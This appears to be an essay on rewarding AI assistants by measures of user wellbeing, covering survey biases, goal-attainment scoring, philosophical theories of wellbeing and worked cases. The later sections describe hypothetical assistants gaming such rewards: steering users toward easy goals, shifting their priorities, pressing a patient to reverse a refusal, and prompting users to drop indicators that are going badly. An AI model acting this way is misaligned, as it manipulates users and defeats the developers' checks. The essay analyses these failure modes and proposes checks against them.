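The strongest evidence that ratings carry objective information comes from averages over very large groups. Oswald and Wu estimated people's satisfaction in each US state, adjusting for income and personal characteristics, and compared it with a ranking of the states that earlier economists had built without asking people how they felt. The ranking used facts such as sunshine, commuting time, violent crime, air quality and hazardous waste sites, weighted by their effect on wages and house prices. The economists reasoned that people accept lower pay or higher rents to live somewhere pleasant.

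Across the 50 states, surveyed satisfaction and the objective ranking correlated at 0.6. New York came last on both. Some states ranked differently on the two, such as Hawaii, which was second in satisfaction but 38th on the objective ranking. The ranking used data from 1990 and the survey ran from 2005 to 2008, which would tend to weaken the match, so 0.6 is a strong result.

The result supports using average ratings to compare large groups, for instance in an audit of two versions of an assistant. It gives much less support to rewarding an assistant for one user's answer on one day. Averaging tens of thousands of answers cancels most individual quirks, so the averages can be accurate even when one person's rating is unreliable. The adjusted differences between states also account for well under 1% of the variation between individuals.

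### Question order, adaptation and shifting standards

What comes before a survey question can change the answer. Deaton reported in 2012 that when Gallup's interviewers asked Americans about politics first, they rated their own lives about 0.6 of a point lower on a ladder from 0 to 10, a drop only slightly smaller than the effect of becoming unemployed. In a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues, students' reported happiness correlated with how often they went on dates at about −0.1 when the happiness question came first, and at about 0.7 when the dating question came first. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled many such experiments in 2005 and found much smaller effects on average. An assistant that has just talked with a user for twenty minutes has far more control over what comes before the question than an interviewer does.

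Ratings also drift back after big events. In 2008, Andrew Clark and colleagues found in twenty years of German data that satisfaction returned to its earlier level after marriage, divorce and widowhood, but showed little sign of recovering in men who stayed unemployed. This adaptation biases ratings only if people's experience of their lives hasn't recovered too. Jason Riis and colleagues checked this in 2005 by prompting 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people to report their mood many times over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, which suggests that much of the adaptation was real.

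In other cases, people change the standard they judge themselves by. In 2005, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked older people to rate their health out of 100. People gave lower ratings when 100 meant perfect health for a 20-year-old than when it meant "perfect health", which suggests that many had been comparing themselves with others their own age. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 2002 that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, reported more illness than people in Bihar, where life expectancy was much lower. Better schooling and medical care had probably made Keralans more aware of their ailments. An assistant that teaches users about symptoms could lower their self-rated health in the same way while improving their actual health.

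Randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant controls for question order and ageing, but not for one version lowering its users' standards.

### Scoring goals that people set for themselves

Goal-attainment scaling tries to combine personal goals with verifiable facts. Kiresuk and Sherman, in *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1968), developed it for a mental health centre in Minneapolis, where therapists had complained that standard questionnaires tested patients on problems they didn't have. Before treatment, a goal selector writes a scale for each of the patient's goals. Zero is the most likely outcome, −2 the worst likely one and +2 the best. The descriptions have to be concrete enough for a stranger to judge. "Returns to school" is one of their examples. The overall score is

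T = 50 + 10 · Σ w_i x_i / √[(1 − ρ) Σ w_i² + ρ (Σ w_i)²],

where x_i is the result on goal i, w_i is that goal's weight and ρ is the assumed average correlation between the goals' results. Kiresuk and Sherman suggest setting ρ at 0.3. If the scales are realistic, T averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

Suppose a job-seeker has three goals.

| Goal | Weight | Expected result (0) | What happened | Score | Score if the selector had expected one level less |
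|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews in three months | 3 | 3 | 5 | +1 | +2 |
| Nights a week with seven hours' sleep | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Visits to her sister each month | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. The denominator is √(0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 36) = √20.6, or 4.54, so T = 50 + 20 / 4.54 = 54.4. With the easier scales, the weighted sum is 8 and T is 67.6. Her life is the same in both cases, but her score rises from slightly above average to higher than about 96% of patients' scores. The score also depends on the weights, and the original results would give 45.6 if the sister had a weight of 3 and the interviews a weight of 1.

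Kiresuk and Sherman expected some of this and built in protections. The goal selector sets the scales before anyone knows which treatment the patient will get, and patients are then randomly assigned to treatments. They preferred that the therapist not know the goals, so that therapy wouldn't narrow to what the scales covered. A follow-up worker who isn't involved in the treatment does the scoring. They also warn that unrealistic scales spoil comparisons over time or between programmes, although a randomised comparison within one programme remains valid.

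An assistant that helps a user write her goals, coaches her towards them and scores the results would remove all three separations. A developer could restore them by having someone else set the scales before the user is assigned to a version of the assistant. Hiding the goals from the assistant would be harder, since the user would probably mention them.

### What people would trade

Surveys can also ask which parts of life matter most. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), an early attempt, asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between improvements in different aspects of wellbeing. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, used numerical choices. Respondents first rated aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between, for example, 4 more points on one aspect and 5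 more on another. If someone prefers 2 more points of financial security to 8 more points of social standing, a point of security must be worth more than four times as much to her as a point of social standing.

The main estimates come from 896 people and 574,282 choices covering 126 aspects. A point on "how satisfied you are with your life" was worth about twice as much as a point on the average aspect, and a point on "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much among parents. When the researchers grouped the aspects by topic, sleep was about average, family health was worth around four times as much, and status was near the bottom. The ten most valued aspects, as listed in the team's conference slides, all involve other people.

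| Rank | Aspect | Closest available record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Your children's health | The children's medical records |
| 2 | Your spouse or partner's health | The partner's medical records |
| 3 | The health of your parents and siblings | Their medical records |
| 4 | The most important people in your life still being alive | Death registers, for anyone who knows whom to look up |
| 5 | Your children being able to live happy lives | None |
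| 6 | The overall wellbeing of your family | None |
| 7 | Your family living a wonderful life | None |
| 8 | The happiness of you and your family | None |
| 9 | Your ability to protect your loved ones | None |
| 10 | The overall wellbeing of you and your family | None |

The first four have records, but the people those records belong to may never have agreed to share them with the developer of an assistant that someone else uses.

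These were hypothetical choices by online workers in the United States, and people may not like to admit that they would trade a child's health for anything. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which wishes someone might play down for fear of looking bad. The answers explained about 15% of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them left the ranking largely unchanged. Asking people directly how important each aspect was gave a similar order. But financial security ranked near the top in the American trade-offs, while Lomas, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships*, a preprint covering 22 countries, found that money ranked below those five, including good character, which no register records either.

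A developer could use such choices to decide how much weight to give each indicator, but one set of weights wouldn't suit everyone. Preferences varied far more within groups of the same age, sex or income than between them, and for many aspects, an extra point was worth most to the people who had the least. The weights would therefore have to change as a user's life changed. The developer would still have to ask the user about most of the top-ranked aspects.

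## Philosophical cases: when the record and the person disagree

Asking the user helps only if her answer is a good guide to how her life is going. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that deprived people's answers often aren't. Their critics reply that no list of outcomes can replace a person's own view of her life. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for someone in itself. Wealth is good only as a means to something else, so a payroll record mostly tracks means to wellbeing.

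### The case for the record

Sen used a survey of widowed people in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows there were badly off in basic health and nutrition. His argument, which Nussbaum shares, runs roughly like this:

1. People who live with deprivation for a long time adjust what they want to what they can get.
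2. When people say how satisfied they are, they compare what they have with what they want.
3. So deprived people may say they are content, and their reports understate the deprivation.
4. Deprivation is bad for people whether or not they mind it.
5. So a measure of how well people live should use facts about their lives, and not just their reports.

Philosophers call wants that have shrunk in this way adaptive preferences. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* treats adaptation as several different processes and notes that researchers still dispute how robust the evidence for it is. *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (2007) summarises a strong form of the argument, in which adapted people's judgements of their own satisfaction are necessarily distorted. That seems too strong, because the dialysis patients' moods really were about as good as healthy people's. Course notes from Pomona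 College also record the objection that the widows may have had other priorities and not been mistaken about their needs.

The key disagreement is over the fourth premise. Someone who thinks only feelings matter will say that a contented person is doing well however poor she is, and more data on adaptation won't settle the question.

The philosopher Jon Elster also criticises adaptive preferences, for a different reason. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he describes them as an unconscious response to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have, and his account involves no standard of what is good for people. If an assistant talks a user out of an ambition until she no longer wants it, Elster's account counts that as a problem even if she is healthy, employed and comfortable afterwards, and records of those outcomes would not show it.

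Even if all five points hold, they may not justify rewarding outcomes. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that the political goal is capability, meaning what people are able to do, and not whether they do it. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both eat nothing, but only the first could have eaten. A payroll record shows whether a woman has a job, but to reward capability, a developer would need to know whether she could have had one, and no office records people's options. Counting job offers would be a rough substitute, but an assistant could then raise the count by collecting offers that nobody would want.

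### The case for the person

The opposing argument starts from the idea that wellbeing is what is good *for* someone:

1. A person's wellbeing is what is good for her, which may differ from what others admire or find useful.
2. Nothing makes her better off unless she has a favourable attitude to it, or would have one if she were informed and thinking clearly.
3. A record shows that something happened, without showing what she thinks of it.
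4. So a record is evidence of her wellbeing only when combined with her attitude.
5. A developer who rewards the outcome regardless is acting on someone else's idea of a good life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls the second premise the resonance constraint. Its weak point is the phrase "or would have". The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no idea what those other lives are like. If only his actual attitudes count, a gardener's life can't be better for him until he wants it, which is hard to believe. If his better-informed attitudes count too, somebody has to estimate them, and a developer can claim to be doing that.

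One could also accept that some things are good for people who don't want them. According to the encyclopedia, such a view could be élitist and still true. Nussbaum admits that her own list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. But Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that treating such preferences as failures of autonomy makes outsiders likely to discount what deprived people think. She prefers to define adaptive preferences using a concept of wellbeing that leaves room for cultural differences. Breakey goes further and defends adaptive preferences against Elster, Sen and Nussbaum.

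The arguments for the record and for the person can both be right about the same user. The user's reports may be biased, and the record may measure things that are irrelevant to their wellbeing.

### Three theories and what an indicator is evidence of

Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three families in 1984, and most philosophers still use his division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

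| Theory | What makes a life go well | What eight hours of recorded sleep is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure and less pain | That she will probably feel better |
| Desire theory | Getting what she wants | Nothing, unless she wants the sleep or something it helps her do |
| Objective-list theory | Certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not she wants them | A good in itself if health is on the list, otherwise a means to one |

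The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Someone on the machine would rate her life ten out of ten, while every outside record showed her lying in a room. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters. The encyclopedia argues that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so pleasure may explain the intuition against the machine.

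Desire theories avoid the experience machine problem, since a person who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating one. But Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and always available, so each day brings one more satisfied desire. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, taking the drug improves your life. An assistant scored on how many goals its user reaches could similarly get her attached to a daily streak of small tasks she had never cared about.

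Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, and others count only the desires a fully informed person would have. A problem for the second view is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that a life spent counting grass is the best life for her. The encyclopedia also raises the more basic objection that people want things because they think them good, so wanting can't be what makes them good.

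These disputes matter little for most users, because a job and a decent night's sleep usually bring pleasure, satisfy desires and support the goods on most objective lists. Lehman and Ngo, in The Gradient, therefore don't choose a theory. They find agreement on concrete factors such as supportive intimate relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotional experiences, none of which official records cover.

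### Smiles without happiness

A hedonist who distrusts questionnaires might look for pleasure in people's faces. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, which a camera could record without anyone being asked questions. Designers would then build this recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that trying to constrain such machines by laws would fail, as fixed sets of expert rules had.

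Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected to Hibbard's measure for years. In a 2003 email that Hibbard quoted, he wrote that a euphoria drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy it. He later asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He also pointed to a newer design in which the machine keeps updating its idea of happiness, with agreement from the people it recognises reinforcing what it learns.

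In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle which of them belongs in the intended category. If the training photos label smiles as positive, and frowns, cats and boats as negative, the labels fit a rule that includes molecular smiley-faces just as well as one that excludes them. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objects that arguments of this kind rely on a strange definition of intelligence. Hibbard looks right about recognition, at least for ordinary photographs, which current models sort much as people do.

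Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect smile detector would not solve the problem. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. He thought the newer design would fail in the same way, because the machine could manufacture the agreement too.

An assistant rewarded for smiles could tell a joke whenever the camera picked up a frown. The smile would be real and the detector accurate, but a user who had lost her job would still be out of work. Objective indicators have the same weakness, though less directly. Payslips are a reliable sign of worthwhile work only if the assistant has no easier way to produce them than helping people into decent jobs.

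### Five cases

**The carer.** A woman leaves an accounts office to look after her father, who has dementia. Her pay stops, and her wristband records broken sleep. An assistant rewarded for employment would gain by bringing up care homes, her pension and the brother who could do more, and by leaving out the benefits she could claim as a carer. It might do this without telling her anything false. A desire theorist would ask whether she wants to do this. A hedonist would ask how her days feel, and they may well feel worse than days at the office. Many objective lists would count caring for a parent as part of a good life. Her records don't cover her father's welfare, though the health of parents and siblings ranked third in the American trade-offs.

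The adaptation argument applies to her too. Families often expect daughters to do the caring, and she may have learned to want what her family expected. Nussbaum's focus on capability suggests asking whether she could have kept the job, with care her father could afford and an employer willing to cut her hours. If she could, there is more reason to trust her choice. An assistant could help her find out, but a reward based on employment records would give it no credit if she turned that option down.

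**The patient.** A man with advanced cancer declines another course of chemotherapy. Suppose he would live 14 months with the treatment, at a quality of life that health economists would score as 0.4 of full health, and 8 months without it, at 0.8.

| Reward | With treatment | Without treatment | Advice that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months survived | 14 | 8 | Accept |
| Quality-adjusted months | 5.6 | 6.4 | Decline |
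| Hospital admissions avoided | Fewer | More | Decline |

The developer's choice of indicator determines the advice before the man says anything. Quality scores usually come from surveys of the public, so even the middle row leaves out his reasons. He may want to be at home, or his granddaughter may be getting married in a year, which could make 14 hard months worthwhile to him. In England, doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment, but an assistant rewarded for survival would have an incentive to reopen the question every evening.

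The conflict between the record and the person is sometimes smaller than it seems. Jennifer Temel and colleagues reported in 2010 that lung cancer patients who received early palliative care had less aggressive treatment at the end of life than those on standard care alone, yet lived longer, with a median survival of 11.6 months compared with 8.9.

A woman leaves her husband of twenty years, who has never been cruel but whom she no longer likes. The marriage registry had counted the marriage as a success. An assistant rewarded for lasting relationships would do better by recommending patience, as would one rewarded for household income, since two homes cost more than one. Of these measures, only her own report shows the trouble, and even that could have misled if years of expecting little had led her to tell surveys that she was fairly satisfied.

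It matters a great deal when the developer asks about satisfaction, because the first months after a separation can be miserable. In an experiment published in 2021, Steven Levitt had people who couldn't make up their minds about a big decision toss a virtual coin. People whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one, and they reported being happier six months later. The volunteers were already undecided, so the result is weak evidence about people who haven't thought of leaving. But it suggests that an assistant rewarded on satisfaction after thirty days could learn to argue that a woman should stay, while one rewarded after six months could learn to argue that the same woman should go.

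**The artist.** A painter sleeps five hours a night because she works best after midnight, and says she feels fine. The record deserves more weight here than in the other cases, because she may be a poor judge of her own alertness. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues found in 2003 that adults limited to six hours a night for two weeks kept getting worse at tests of attention while feeling only slightly sleepy. Sen had a similar worry about how deprived people judge their own health.

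An assistant that told her about this once would help her on any of the three theories, and she might still decide that the paintings are worth it. An assistant rewarded for her hours of sleep has a reason to go on, by filling her evenings with reminders and praising each early night, and it loses no reward for the pictures she doesn't paint. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh her achievement against her health, and there is no agreed way to do that.

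**The mourner.** A man's wife died four months ago. He sleeps seven hours, goes to work, sees friends on Sundays and meets the fitness goals he set last year. He says the days are empty. An assistant rewarded on those records already scores close to the maximum, so talking with him about his wife would not increase its reward. The risk is that it will neglect him, rather than pressure him as in the other four cases.

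Mood scores would not solve this, since they would again reward the assistant for steering him away from painful subjects. Many bereaved people wouldn't take a pill that ended their grief overnight, because they think of grieving as part of having loved someone. A hedonist can say that the pill would be good for him and that he would be wrong to refuse it, while a desire theorist would side with him.

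### Letting users choose their indicators

One compromise is to let each user pick which outcomes count. The carer would drop employment and the painter would drop sleep. This answers the objection that the developer is imposing values, and the record can still be used to check whether the assistant is helping with what the user chose. However, the user may make that choice with the assistant's help. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to consult assistants when "choosing life goals", and foresee assistants influencing who people want to become.

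Suppose a user has time for one goal this spring. She could try to make peace with her brother, which has a 25% chance of working, or walk 8,000 steps a day, which has an 80% chance. Reconciliation would be worth 10 to her and walking 1, so the expected benefit is 2.5 for reconciliation and 0.8 for walking. If the assistant earns one point for any goal she reaches, it earns 0.8 points on average by steering her towards walking and 0.25 by steering her towards reconciliation. If only verified goals count, reconciliation earns it nothing, since no sensor detects it.

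Weighting each goal by the importance she gives it makes the reward for the brother 2.5 and the reward for the steps 0.8, but the assistant could influence those weights, because she sets them and talks to it every day. If it persuades her over a few weeks that fitness matters four times as much as she thought, the reward for the steps rises to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the assistant gets more reward by steering her toward them again. Parfit's drug works the same way, by creating a new desire that is easy to satisfy.

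She could choose her goals before her first conversation, as with the sealed envelope, or with help from a person who gains nothing from the results, as goal-attainment scaling requires. Either option would limit the influence but make the goals harder to revise. She would still face the orphan monk's difficulty, because she can choose only from possibilities she knows about, and whoever writes the list of options decides what those are.

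Developers could also check for steering by randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing their goals after three months. If one group has shifted from goals about their brothers to goals about step counts, that version is probably steering them, though honest advice may cause some of the shift.

### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues, who propose the opt-in wellbeing mode, acknowledge that an assistant's pushback could become coercive. They want users to choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its disagreement based on the user's stated goals or the evidence, and users could always overrule it or switch modes.

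Thinking that something is good for a person doesn't by itself justify pressing it on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very élitist view of wellbeing and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Autonomy could also count as a good in its own right on the list. So a developer may believe that the painter would be better off sleeping more and still decline to reward an assistant for getting her to do so. Nussbaum similarly aims at capability and treats choice as central, though she concedes that many people don't reason the way her ideal of choice describes.

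Consent at the start protects users, but someone who agrees to a coach can't foresee everything it will try. An option labelled "wellbeing mode" is also awkward to decline. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people, and say that these choices need auditing too.

They also want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, so that a user could discount a coach's enthusiasm for her step count as she would a salesman's. But people may not discount enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with advice from people who earned more when the guesses were high. Participants who were told about this incentive still didn't correct for it enough.

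The right to overrule has to extend to the reward. If the painter tells her assistant to stop talking about sleep but her short nights still lower its score, training will favour assistants that find gentler ways to keep bringing it up. If sleep stops counting as soon as she objects, the assistant may gain from her objections. For example, if it scores 0.9 on her steps and 0.3 on her sleep, its average is 0.6, and removing sleep raises that to 0.9. It would therefore benefit from encouraging her to drop whatever is going badly. A developer could prevent the jump by freezing the sleep score at 0.3 after she opts out, which keeps the average at 0.6. The assistant would gain nothing from that objection, but it could still gain by prompting her to drop an indicator just before it got worse.
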